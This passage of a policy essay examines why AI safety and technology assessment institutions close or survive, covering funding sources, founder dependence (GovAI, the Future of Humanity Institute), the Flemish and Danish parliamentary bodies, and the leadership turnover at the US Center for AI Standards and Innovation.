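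Government contracts give centres a source of money other than philanthropists. Epoch AI has done paid work for Britain's technology department and the European Union's AI Office. American universities can apply for about $1.5 million each from AI Forge, a joint programme of two federal research funders, but the awards last only a year. Contracts usually pay for a defined project and do little to cover salaries between projects. Some of the work has to stay confidential, which Epoch AI accepts as an exception to its rule of publishing. Governments also change, and many of their budgets depend on a yearly vote.

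AI companies have the most money and the most obvious interest in the results. Manifund lists several recent offers. Nvidia has promised computing power that it values at $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, which includes model safety. But groups cannot pay salaries with computing power, and the Foundation has no application process for safety groups. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies set up through their industry body in 2023 with more than $10 million, announced no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026.

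The larger problem is lost independence. A group that tests a company's models cannot easily publish bad news about a customer it needs. Epoch AI tries to limit this risk by insisting on editorial control, publishing most of its results and disclosing who paid. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their staff. Coefficient Giving gives away its stakes in AI companies so it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees recommend. These rules help, but a group can follow all of them and still avoid a subject that might upset its largest customer.

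A levy on the whole industry could weaken that pressure by separating the company that pays from the group that does the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies. A company could no longer choose a lenient auditor or drop a strict one. But the fees would be voluntary, so unless customers, insurers or regulators demanded an accredited audit, companies could stop paying when the findings became inconvenient, and they might all stop in the same recession. A standards body funded by voluntary industry fees would have the same weakness. A compulsory levy would be steadier, but Congress would have to pass it over the objections of the companies paying it. Either way, the money would mostly support auditing,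 so basic research and policy groups would still need donors.

### The case for short grants

Some funders would call this protection a mistake, because nobody can tell in advance which new groups will do good work. One-year grants let a funder try many groups and stop supporting the weak ones, while a group with ten years of funding could carry on long after its work stopped being useful. In November 2022 a commenter on Open Philanthropy's announcement argued that if the bottom fifth of FTX-funded projects were not worth funding, it was better to let them close, with perhaps three months' money to help staff move on.

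The Center for AI Policy's history gives this view some support. The Center hired as fast as it could find suitable people, most of its founding volunteers left early, and some hires ended up in jobs that did not suit them. Funders may have noticed these problems. Open Philanthropy was spending much more on AI safety that year, so a general shortage of money cannot explain why it turned the Center down.

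But short grants work as discipline only if refusals reflect the quality of the work and the group learns what was wrong. Arkose got very little feedback from funders and often none, so it could not have fixed whatever they disliked. Apart Research lost its grant from the Long-Term Future Fund despite its high ranking. Funders can also base decisions on things other than the work. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced a grant it had recommended to a researcher, then withdrew it three days later because of the researcher's public statements.

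The argument for short grants is strongest for new and unproven groups, because a funder has little evidence by which to judge them. It is much weaker for a testing centre that has done good work for five years, because its experienced staff will start looking for other jobs well before the money runs out. Green-Lowe was encouraging the Center's staff to look for other jobs while still appealing for donations. A reasonable compromise would be a short first grant, then longer ones for groups that do well, with a year's notice and written reasons before the funder ends its support.

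## Dependence on a founder or director as the cause

A centre with several independent funders can still lose them all at once if they gave because they trusted its director. A common explanation for closures is that institutions built around one person rarely survive that person's departure or disgrace. Many research centres start out dependent on their founder, because someone with an unusual idea has to win over the first donors and colleagues personally.

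These personal ties are part of the founder's value. Medeiros (2021) used confidential records from Brazil's central bank to study lending to startups whose founders had died prematurely, and concluded that founders matter for a young firm's access to credit. A donor judging a new research group has less evidence than a bank, which can examine a firm's accounts and collateral, so personal trust probably matters more to the donor.

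A founder may also keep sole authority over some decisions, or neglect administration in favour of research. In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt accused Bostrom of doing both at the Future of Humanity Institute. A centre known mainly as its founder's creation shares the founder's reputation, so an old email from the founder can damage the centre too.

All of this is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how research centres fare after their founders leave. The best figures on founder departures are for newspapers, magazines and startups.

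### Newspapers, magazines and startups

In 1984 the sociologist Glenn Carroll reported that newspapers were more likely to close after replacing the person in charge. Haveman (1993), in *Ghosts of Managers Past*, found the same among small telephone companies in Iowa, though the danger faded over time. But Singh, House and Tucker (1986) found that voluntary service organisations were more likely to survive after a change of chief executive. Those organisations were nonprofits, so they resemble an AI safety centre more closely than newspapers or telephone companies do.

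Haveman and Khaire (2004), in *Survival beyond succession?*, looked at founders in particular, following 2,593 American magazines founded between 1741 and 1860, of which 2,040 closed during that period. Some of these magazines depended on their founders' own work. The novelist Charles Brockden Brown, for example, wrote almost everything original in his *Literary Magazine*, which lasted from 1803 to 1807.

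In Haveman and Khaire's model, the departure of a founding editor multiplied a magazine's risk of closure by about 1.74 (a coefficient of 0.553). For a founding publisher, who looked after the money and the printing, the multiplier was about 1.42 and not statistically significant. They conclude that editors mattered more because editors shaped what a magazine stood for. That may be true, but their estimates are too rough to establish it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the editor's multiplier runs from about 1.1 to 2.7, which includes the publisher's 1.42.

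They also report that religious and reforming magazines suffered most from losing a founding editor. Each step up a three-point scale of ideological zeal multiplied the extra risk by about 1.5. However, the label in their results table runs the scale in the opposite direction from the text, and if the label is right, the most zealous magazines suffered least. If the text is right, the finding would be bad news for AI safety centres, whose founders often have a cause.

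Outside support may matter too. Magazines tied to a church, college or learned society ordinarily had about a 37 per cent lower risk of closing, but it is unclear whether such ties also helped them survive the loss of a founder.

### Do leaders leave because the institution is failing?

An editor may leave because the magazine is already failing, and this alone could produce an effect as large as the one Haveman and Khaire found. Suppose 50 of 100 magazines are in trouble. Each year 20 per cent of the troubled magazines and 5 per cent of the healthy ones close, whether or not the editor stays. Editors leave half of the troubled magazines but only a tenth of the healthy ones. The closure rate would then be 17.5 per cent among magazines whose editor left and about 10 per cent among the others, even though no magazine closed because its editor left.

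| | Troubled | Healthy | Expected closures | Share that close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor leaves | 25 | 5 | 5.25 | 17.5% |
| Editor stays | 25 | 45 | 7.25 | 10.4% |

In this example, the magazines that lost their editors close about 1.7 times as often, even though losing an editor does no harm. Haveman and Khaire could not rule this out because they lacked reliable circulation figures for many of the magazines they studied, so they could not tell which were already in trouble.

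There is direct evidence that trouble comes before a leader's departure. Gutiérrez, Núñez Nickel and Gomez-Mejia (1997), in *Executive Transitions, Firm Performance, Organizational Survival*, studied all 276 daily newspapers published in Spain between 1966 and 1993, and found that executives left sooner when their newspaper performed poorly. They also found that newspapers with more changes of leadership survived longer, and took this as evidence that replacing executives helps. But newspapers that survive longer have more time to change leaders, so the two would be correlated even if replacing executives did no good.

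The problems of OpenAI's Superalignment team probably went beyond dependence on its two leaders, since by Leike's account it had struggled to get computing power before they resigned. If they had stayed, the team might have continued in name but still lacked the computing power it needed.

Founder deaths give a cleaner test of how much a founder matters, because a firm's poor performance rarely causes them. Becker and Hvide (2022), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs. Small startups became more likely to close. Larger ones mainly grew more slowly, and their sales ended up about 60 per cent lower on average than they would otherwise have been. In an earlier version of the study, which compared each firm with a similar one whose founder had lived, survival was about 20 per cent lower two years after the death. Becker and Hvide think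 the damage came from losing someone special rather than from the disruption of a handover. If so, even a smooth handover would prevent only part of it.

So founders do matter to young firms, and the reverse explanation cannot account for all of the effect. It is less certain how much of this applies to research centres. A small centre resembles a startup in that one person may hold much of its knowledge and many of its contacts. But a startup's founder usually owns a large part of the firm, and heirs may prefer to sell or close it after the founder dies, whereas nobody inherits a research centre. A departing director can also give six months' notice, introduce a successor to the donors and answer questions afterwards. Becker and Hvide's figures are therefore probably closer to a worst case than to the effect of a planned departure.

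### How the Centre for the Governance of AI changed its director

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) lost its founder and its host at the same time and is now larger than the institute it came from. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it in 2018 as part of the Future of Humanity Institute. According to GovAI, it succeeded two earlier groups, one started at Yale in 2016 and the other at Oxford in 2017.

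In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at the AI company DeepMind. Oxford told the group that he could not hold both posts. GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his position at the university, so his move ended the centre's place there.

GovAI decided to become a spin-out, a group that leaves its host and continues as a separate legal organisation. Its leaders had already considered setting up a nonprofit, partly because it would involve much less administration, and most of the group's members were based outside Oxford anyway. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates GovAI's independence to June 2021.

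Full legal independence took longer. For a time GovAI had a fiscal sponsor, a charity that takes legal responsibility for a project without charitable status. The sponsor, Effective Ventures, let GovAI run its own affairs, but the sponsor's trustees had the final authority. GovAI's advisory board could only make recommendations, which GovAI promised to follow, until the new organisation was ready and the board's members could become its trustees. GovAI is now a US nonprofit with a British subsidiary, a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders.

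The change of director was also gradual. Dafoe at first planned to stay on as co-leader. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, became acting director. *Ben Garfinkel*, a biography on the website of the Washington think tank CNAS, still gives him that title. Garfinkel is now executive director, and Dafoe is one of GovAI's many unpaid or outside affiliates.

GovAI's main funders kept funding it. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy had provided about four-fifths of that money, so its refusal alone could have ended the experiment. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*, an automatically compiled record, lists two further Open Philanthropy grants totalling almost $3 million. Another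 Longterm Wiki record shows $756,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, but $696,000 of it was a matching pledge.

In November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed 60 people, not counting affiliates and board members. More than a dozen of them work in operations, personnel or executive support. In its last years, the Future of Humanity Institute had part of one administrator's time. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 its most productive year for research and plans a larger presence in Washington.

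This case shows that a centre can survive its founder's departure, but the conditions were unusually good. Dafoe left for another job rather than in disgrace, his successor already knew the work, and money for the field was growing. Leaving Oxford also freed GovAI from the freeze that was shrinking its parent institute. If Dafoe had stayed, GovAI might still have been part of the Future of Humanity Institute when the university closed it less than three years later, so his departure may have saved the group.

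GovAI had a conflict of interest because it studied the regulation of AI companies while a co-leader worked for one. When someone questioned this on the Effective Altruism Forum, GovAI answered that people with a clear conflict would stay out of the relevant decisions. A founder who remains available after leaving is useful, but the founder's new employer may have views on what the centre publishes.

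### Other founders and directors

| Institution | Founder or first director | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Daddario left in 1977 | Near-collapse under the next director, recovery under Gibbons, closure in 1995 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Ó hÉigeartaigh now runs a programme at another Cambridge centre | Outlasted its Oxford sibling |
| Global Priorities Institute | Vivalt succeeded Greaves | Closed in July 2025 |
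| Future of Humanity Institute | Bostrom was still director at the end | Closed in April 2024 |

The Global Priorities Institute fits this explanation best. Its second director was only on leave from another post, so a donor considering a multi-year grant might reasonably have wanted to know who would be in charge. But the order of events is weak evidence that leadership caused the closure, because money may have run out first and made the director's job harder to fill.

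The Office of Technology Assessment struggled under Peterson after its first director left, but it lasted another 18 years. The problem seems to have been a poor match between Peterson and the office's political position, which the board could correct by choosing someone else. A centre with enough money to survive one bad appointment can try another director.

Bostrom never left his institute, although it is often the first example people give of dependence on a founder. Dependence on him may instead have damaged the institute by leaving a poor manager in charge of its relations with Oxford. If so, it needed a change of leader. Senior staff discussed handing management to a chief executive, which might have helped before the freeze.

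Leaders can also stay in their jobs when they should leave. Gutiérrez and colleagues estimated that chief executives at Spanish newspapers close to failure kept their jobs for about seven years, and editors for about two. The chief executives almost always belonged to the owning family or were close to it. The editors had less influence over strategy but lost their jobs sooner over the results.

### What a board, a deputy and a written plan can do

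A board can ask for accounts, meet the main donors itself and appoint an acting director at short notice. It can also recognise that a founder is a better researcher than manager and split the job. All this requires legal authority. GovAI's advisory board had no such authority when GovAI had a fiscal sponsor, and a university centre's board usually has none either, because the university employs the director. If the founder chose friends for the board, they may have the authority but never use it.

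Even a board with full authority to remove a leader cannot make employees or donors accept the decision. Two of GovAI's four directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were on the OpenAI board that dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days.

Having a deputy makes a change of director less risky. *The Effect of CEO Succession on Stockholder Wealth in Large Firms* (Worrell and Davidson, 1987) examined large American companies whose chief executives had died between 1966 and 1982. Share prices rose when a company announced a successor from inside, but showed no clear reaction to an outsider. Investors can be wrong, and a large company has many more candidates than a centre with fifteen staff. Still, a deputy who has already negotiated with the host and reported to the donors has less to learn.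 Deputies can't gain that experience if the founder still takes every important meeting.

Deputies also leave. Jade Leung, who helped found and lead GovAI, went on to OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. A centre that trains good successors will lose some of them to employers that pay more or have more power, so it needs at least two people who could take over.

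A centre probably also does better if it avoids changing everything at once. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), a study of young technology companies in Silicon Valley, argues that replacing a founding chief executive with an outsider destabilises a company, but that changing the founders' approach to employment destabilises it more. GovAI did change its employer and its leader together, though it kept its subject and promoted from within. A centre can also change too little. A study of 33,000 startups, described by Rice Business, found that firms that lost a founder often became less likely to move or change industry, even when they were struggling. A new director may hesitate to drop a founder's favourite project long after it has stopped being useful.

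A written succession plan costs little, and its most useful part may be the provision for a leader's temporary absence. RJI, a journalism institute that advises news organisations, recommends starting there. The plan should specify who can sign contracts, approve spending and speak for the centre from the first day, and the bank and the host need to agree to it beforehand. Oxford would deal only with the director during Bostrom's suspension, so an internal plan would have changed nothing unless the university had already accepted a deputy's authority.

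## Does serving a parliament directly protect an institution?

A parliamentary technology assessment office has only one main client, which is harder to replace than a director. Specialists disagree about whether this makes the office safer from closure. Some think a body that is part of a parliament's daily work is safe because members need it. Others think distance from politicians and a public following offer better protection, because a parliament can end an office that serves it with one budget vote.

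People who do this work hold both views. *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012) compares the main European bodies in chapters written partly by those bodies' staff. The German chapter puts serving parliament's needs first among the reasons for its office's success. The Flemish chapter argues that depending on parliament for money made its institute "intrinsically vulnerable". Lars Klüver, director of the Danish Board of Technology, told interviewers that parliament was not always the most important audience, and that he did not want every project judged by its relevance to members.

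Neither closeness to parliament nor distance from it protected the institutions in Flanders and Denmark. The Flemish institute was about as close to its parliament as a separate body can be, while Danish law kept members of parliament off the Danish institution's board. The decisions to close the two came 22 days apart, in the autumn of 2011.

### The Flemish institute

The Flemish parliament voted unanimously in July 2000 to create the Institute Society and Technology. It was a separate legal body, but it worked inside the parliament building and used the parliament's finance and personnel services. Members of parliament held half the seats on its board, and the full parliament approved its budget and staff numbers. After five years, outside evaluators praised its work but recommended closer ties to parliament, so committees got a simpler way to ask for quick advice.

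Eight people worked there, two of them four days a week. The budget had fallen from about €1.5 million a year to €1.3 million, and only 3 or 4 per cent of it came from outside parliament. The staff contracted out most of the research to universities and consultants.

In November 2010 the Bureau, the group of members that runs the parliament, set up a working group to review three bodies attached to the parliament: the technology institute, the Flemish Peace Institute and the office of the children's rights commissioner. According to EPTA, the Green representative walked out in May 2011, complaining that the group was jumping to the conclusion that bodies should close. In October the Bureau accepted the group's advice to close the technology institute, with every party except the Greens in favour.

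The official reason for the closure was that a parliament should not finance research, although this one had done so for a decade. The regional election of 2009 had moved Flanders to the right and put budget cuts on the agenda. Some politicians also still saw the institute as a project of the social democrats and Greens, who had campaigned for it. But the social democrats also agreed to close it, so hostility to those parties can't be the whole explanation.

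Of the institute's 62 projects, 17 led to recommendations to parliament, and six parliamentary resolutions explicitly drew on them. That is a respectable record for a staff of eight, but most members could probably have done their jobs without the institute. Working in the same building gave the staff access to members without making members depend on them.

Closeness to parliament may also have stopped the institute from finding other allies. The Flemish chapter reports that fear of budget cuts or "sudden death" discouraged the institute from being more provocative in public debates. It relied on reports and its website rather than opinion articles or television interviews. Some interviewees thought its links with industry and research centres were weaker than its links with politicians.

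The other two bodies under review also belonged to parliament, but they outlasted the institute. The children's rights commissioner handles complaints from the public, and members would have found it harder to argue that a research organisation could take over that work.

### The Danish board

In the mid-1980s, a minority government in Denmark gave the opposition some room for its own initiatives. One member each from three opposition parties, the Social Democrats, the Social Liberals and the Socialist People's Party, used it to push for a technology assessment body, and their efforts led to the Danish board. A parliamentary committee supervised the board at first. A new law in 1995 transferred supervision to a ministry, because the Danish constitution separates parliament from the executive.

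The 1995 law barred members of parliament from the governing board. The minister chose the chair and three members, while unions, employers, local authorities and other organisations nominated the remaining seven. A larger council of up to 50 people included representatives of consumers, conservationists and the city of Copenhagen. The board chose its own subjects, and its staff could contact members of parliament without going through the minister.

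The board employed Klüver, nine project managers, five IT and administrative staff, and five to ten assistants, mostly students. The state gave it 10.5 million kroner (about €1.4 million) in 2011, and outside projects brought in a similar amount. The board therefore met most of the recommendations in the second view.

The board had already survived one attempt to close it. In 2001 a new right-wing government put it on what became known as the government's "death list" of committees and councils. Parliament rescued it, though with a large budget cut. Ten years later the same three parties that had created the board took office as a centre-left coalition, and within weeks they agreed to close it.

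According to Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill to repeal the board's founding law, all the parties in parliament agreed on 15 November 2011 to add 300 million kroner to a research reserve, funded partly by ending the board's grant. Ending the grant did help pay for the increase, but it covered only 3.5 per cent of it, so the parties could have found the money elsewhere.

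Falling demand explains this closure better than political turnover does, since the founders' own parties had just taken power. EPTA reports that Danish politics had hardened into left and right blocs over the previous ten years, so the parties had less use for independent assessments that might help them compromise. Requests for parliamentary hearings had fallen sharply in the previous five years, and organising hearings was one of the board's main services to members.

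It probably also mattered that the parties' research spokespeople negotiated the deal, since they presumably cared most about getting more money for research. The board's grant was a small item in a package that every party wanted to sign. Ganzevles and van Est report that the board turned out to have broad support in parliament in the months after the agreement, but that by then the deal was hard to reopen.

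Foreign supporters were also late. EPTA's (2011) open letter to the Danish parliament about the "possible decision" to close the board was dated 18 November, three days after the deal. Members of every party group in the German parliament objected as well, in the Bundestag's *Statement for the parliamentary hearing*.

Because the board existed by law, only another law could close it, and the government had to consult the public on a draft bill. It received 111 replies, of which one supported the closure and 100 criticised it or how the parties had decided on it. Many pointed out that nobody had evaluated the board first. The critics included universities, unions, industry associations and the Lord Mayor of Copenhagen. Some came from the kinds of organisation that had seats on the board's council.

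Horst (2014), in *On the weakness of strong ties*, argues instead that the Danish public gave the board little active support, possibly because it had become so established. According to *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies*, she argues that Danes had come to take public debate about technology for granted, and that many seemed not to know the board existed. Her argument is compatible with the consultation results if most of the board's support came from organisations. The board's consensus conferences, at which ordinary citizens questioned experts and wrote up their conclusions, had made it famous among specialists abroad but had not given it a mass following in Denmark.

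### The board becomes a foundation

The replies helped the state board negotiate but did not save it. The board asked the minister either to renew its budget from 2013 or to let it become a private foundation, and the minister agreed to the foundation. The foundation took over on 20 June 2012. The state gave it about €1 million to help cover the cost of the change and its expected losses in 2012 and 2013.

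The board's outside projects made this possible. The foundation expected to start with a turnover of €1.4 million from them, half the board's usual turnover. The Flemish institute had almost no outside income, so it would have had little money to do the same. Parliament also cannot vote to close the foundation, because it is a private body, though it now has to please paying clients.

It is still open. It merged with another Danish organisation, DeltagerDanmark, in 2023 and took the name Democracy X in 2024. According to companydata.dk, its revenue fell from 42.7 million kroner in 2023 to 37 million in 2024, and it went from a small profit to a loss of 1.6 million. It is much larger than the foundation was in 2012, but the merger makes it hard to tell how much it would have grown by itself.

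The service to parliament has held up less well. The Danish Board of Technology's *Merger of organisations* describes the foundation's ambition as becoming the "preferred partner for public authorities and civil society". EPTA's *Denmark* notes that Democracy X still often works with members of parliament, but it has been only an associate member of the European network since 2017. Becoming a foundation saved the organisation, but parliament lost a publicly funded body with a legal duty to advise it.

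### Canada, Baden-Württemberg and Wallonia

The Science Council of Canada advised the government rather than parliament, and it became more distant from the government over time. It began with 25 members, a mix of scientists and senior civil servants. Later it had 30 outside experts and no civil servants, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. This made the council more independent, but it also left no senior official with a personal stake in its work.

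Between 1985 and 1992 the government set up new advisory bodies focused on the commercial use of research. The council was known for promoting an older goal, Canada's technological independence, and was slow to adjust. Ministers could therefore close it without losing their only source of advice. The February 1992 budget, as quoted by Dufour and Kinder, proposed to eliminate, merge, defer or privatise 46 public bodies, and listed the council first among those to be eliminated.

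The Science Council of Canada planned *Reaching for Tomorrow* (1992) as the first in a series of annual reviews of the country's science policy. A yearly review might have given ministers and members of parliament a regular reason to use the council, but the first edition came out in June 1992, the month the council closed.

The Academy for Technology Assessment in Baden-Württemberg was legally a foundation, like the Danish board's successor, but the state government funded it and could close it. Supporters of the closure suggested that many other institutions could do the same work, as members of the US Congress had argued about their own office. The academy sent out an open letter of protest from its staff on 2 December 2002 (TA-Akademie, 2002), but it closed a year later. Erwin Teufel, a Christian Democrat, led the state both when the academy opened and when it closed, so a change of government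 did not cause the closure.

Neither case shows whether closeness to a parliament protects an institution. Both are evidence that distance from politicians is not enough, at least while one government provides all the funding. Calling an institution a foundation gives it little extra protection if it has no income of its own.

Politicians in Wallonia, the French-speaking region south of Flanders, never started using their technology assessment body. In 1994 a minister proposed giving the job to a science council that belonged to the region's economic and social council. The science council completed four studies but never received a formal request from the Walloon parliament or government, and it gave up the task in 2002. Its most successful activities explained science to the public, which suggests that public interest alone does not protect a body whose official clients ignore it.

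### Three bodies that stayed open

| Body | Started | Who employs the staff | Main users | Pressure it faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, Britain | 1989 | Parliament | Members of both Houses | Temporary funding until 2001; later, no growth in permanent staff |
| Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag, Germany | 1990 | Karlsruhe Institute of Technology | Members and committees of the Bundestag | A contract that needs renewing |
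| Rathenau Institute, Netherlands | 1986 | Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences | Parliament, ministries and the public | Repeated changes in its methods and tasks |

None of these pressures was as serious as the Danish "death list". The three survivors may have been better protected or had less determined opponents.

The British office is the closest of the three to its parliament. Donations funded it at first, then Parliament paid for it for limited periods before making it permanent. It has little prospect of more permanent staff, so it has used outside sponsors to bring in more temporary fellows. It also tries to give individual members a reason to read its work. For a briefing on anaerobic digestion, which turns organic waste into gas, staff matched more than 60 existing and planned plants to constituencies and sent the briefing to the members who represent them. This is cheap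 and reaches members who do not sit on a science committee.

In Germany, each party group in the Bundestag has a rapporteur, a member who follows the office's work. For a study of what would happen in a large power cut, the staff did a preliminary study and then the main one, discussed the draft with the rapporteurs, and presented the results at a public committee meeting. Members from every party therefore had a part in the study before it came out. The staff work for an outside research institute, which gives them some distance from the politicians they advise. The German chapter lists "the right 'distance'" among the office's strengths, along with consensus between the parties and careful use of publicity.

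This arrangement seems to combine the advantages of both views, but the Bundestag could end the office by not renewing the contract. So far the users seem satisfied. In their letter about Denmark, the rapporteurs of all the party groups said they highly valued their own office's support. This was easy to say, but Danish members made no such joint statement for their board before agreeing to close it.

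The Rathenau Institute is the best match for the Danish board. Both began in the mid-1980s, and the Danish founders took ideas from the Dutch. Both rely at least partly on public funding, and both advise politicians and try to stimulate public debate. But in 2004 the Rathenau Institute added a department that studies how the Dutch science system works, and it later planned regular risk assessments for government departments. A ministry that closed the institute would have lost information it used, which may have protected the institute. Its place in the national academy may also have helped. Comparing only these two bodies is not enough to separate the two explanations.

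Two other survivors show that a body can last with almost no parliamentary demand or almost no staff. Austria's Institute of Technology Assessment had a weak relationship with its parliament and got through budget problems with work for ministries and international projects. According to EPTA, parliamentary officials prepare the meetings of the Catalan parliament's advisory council, and scientific institutions write its reports with their own staff and resources. This leaves almost nothing to cut, but a council of this kind may do very little when members lose interest. It was also the model for the committee that the Flemish parliament briefly considered.

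### What the comparative studies can explain

Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez (2003) argue in *Shaping the impact* that the connection between technology assessment and politics depends on the institutional context of the work. Denmark fits this quite well. The board came about because a minority government had to share the agenda with the opposition, and the later division into blocs reduced demand for its work. Flanders fits less well, since the institute's formal place in parliament was much the same in 2011 as when members had voted for it unanimously.

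Left-wing parties did much to found technology assessment bodies in Europe, and according to the Belgian study, presenting the work as neutral hides this. If party politics is as important as the study suggests, right-wing governments should be the main threat to these bodies. That fits the Danish scare of 2001 and part of the Flemish case, but not the Danish closure, which a left-wing government proposed and every party supported.

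Ganzevles and van Est concentrate on a body's links with parliament, government, science and society. They argue that finding demand outside parliament gives a body more sources of money. Denmark's foundation, the Rathenau Institute and the Austrian institute all support this. They also sort 16 bodies by which of these four groups take part in running them:

| Who takes part | Bodies | Closed by the end of 2012 |
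|---|---|---|
| Mainly parliament | Finland, France, Greece, Italy | None |
| Parliament and science | Catalonia, European Parliament, Germany, Britain, US Office of Technology Assessment | The US office |
| Parliament, science and society | Flanders, Denmark | The Flemish institute and the Danish state board |
| Science and government | Austria | None |
| All four | Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, US Government Accountability Office | None |

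They place Denmark in the third row as a foundation, but the state board also had strong links with outside organisations, so it belongs in the same half of the table. One of the nine bodies in the first two rows closed, compared with two of the seven in the others. At first sight parliament looks like the safer partner. But if three closures had struck the 16 bodies at random, the chance that at least two would fall among those seven is:

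(21 × 9 + 35) / 560 = 0.4

There are 560 ways to choose three bodies out of 16. Of these, 21 × 9 = 189 include two from the seven and one from the nine, and 35 include three from the seven. A gap at least this large in the same direction would therefore appear by chance four times in ten.

It would be unfair to add Canada and Baden-Württemberg to the bottom group, because both bodies are known to have closed and similar government advisers that survived would still be left out. Adding them would make the gap look much bigger, with four closures among nine bodies. The original 16 are skewed towards survivors instead, because apart from the American office, Ganzevles and van Est mostly studied bodies that were still working when the study began. Kaufman's count of US agencies has the same flaw.

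Neither closeness to parliament nor distance from it is enough to keep an institution open. The Flemish institute closed even though its offices were inside parliament, and the Danish state board closed even though politicians were barred from its governing board. There are too few cases to tell how much closeness or distance changes the odds of survival. The same law governed the Danish state board in 2001, when parliament rescued it, and in 2011, when parliament gave it up, but by 2011 members were asking for its hearings much less often. This suggests that regular use by members protects a body more than its formal position does, though the all-party budget deal may have been just as important.

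## Does closeness to the White House protect the US AI testing centre?

Regular use might protect a body that works for a president as well as one that works for a parliament. The US centre is a test case, because White House officials became more involved in running it during 2026. That same year, it lost two directors, and the administration told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

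### Surviving the change of president

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki, the institute started with $10 million, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, took over in February 2024. The institute could not require companies to submit models. Instead it relied on voluntary agreements, and made the first of these in 2024 with the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

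When the new Trump administration was cutting the federal workforce in early 2025, the institute's supporters feared it would lose many of its experts. Its work continued despite the cuts, and in July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that many people still thought it had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning OpenAI's models. Transformer, an AI news site funded mostly by Coefficient Giving, is sympathetic to the centre's mission, but its article also criticises how little the centre can do.

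In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The centre would still evaluate AI systems, but it would also help American companies to innovate. By March 2026, when NIST (2026) presented the centre's work, it had five focus areas:

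- spreading the use of AI through the US economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- helping to deploy American AI securely
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Of the five, secure deployment is the closest to the institute's original job. None mentions AI systems that deceive their operators or escape their control, though the centre's staff may have studied such systems under another heading.

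The change of task probably did more to save the centre than any ally in the White House. The centre stayed open in 2025, when the same administration closed many advisory committees. Greasley and Hanretty suggest that bodies survive by adjusting to new ministers. This seems to fit the centre, although the administration may have made the adjustment for it. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also gave the centre a job that Republicans wanted done, checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. All this happened before Lutnick invited White House officials to help manage the centre, so their help cannot explain why it survived 2025.

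### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre, but he was out within days. In an early report, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) quotes the department as saying that Burns was still completing the hiring process when it picked someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve. According to later accounts, Burns had already been in the job for four days. The trade publication MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the administration removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

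The reported motive is plausible. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. There was also a reasonable argument against Burns, who would have overseen tests of models from Anthropic, a former employer, during its dispute with the government. But Commerce did not publicly make that argument, and Christiano kept his post despite having worked at OpenAI. Barring people who have worked at leading AI companies would exclude many who know how to test the most advanced models.

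Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He then spent three years at the research organisation MITRE before becoming an adviser at Commerce, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). He resigned from the centre on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. But in April the department's spokesman had presented Fall as "the next Director" of the centre, and the statement Mitchell quotes includes no time limit.

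Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, cited public reporting in a letter to Lutnick that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. The first news reports, by Axios and Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, describe Fall's departure only as a resignation, so the evidence of political interference is much stronger for Burns than for Fall.

Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head of the centre. Commerce expected to announce a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November, 111 days after Fall's resignation. Raman also has to run the rest of NIST, and an acting head is usually in a poor position to argue with the White House about what the centre may publish.

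### The halt to public reports

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. In it, he asked companies to give the government voluntary access to a new model for up to 30 days before wider release. He told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with companies and researchers.

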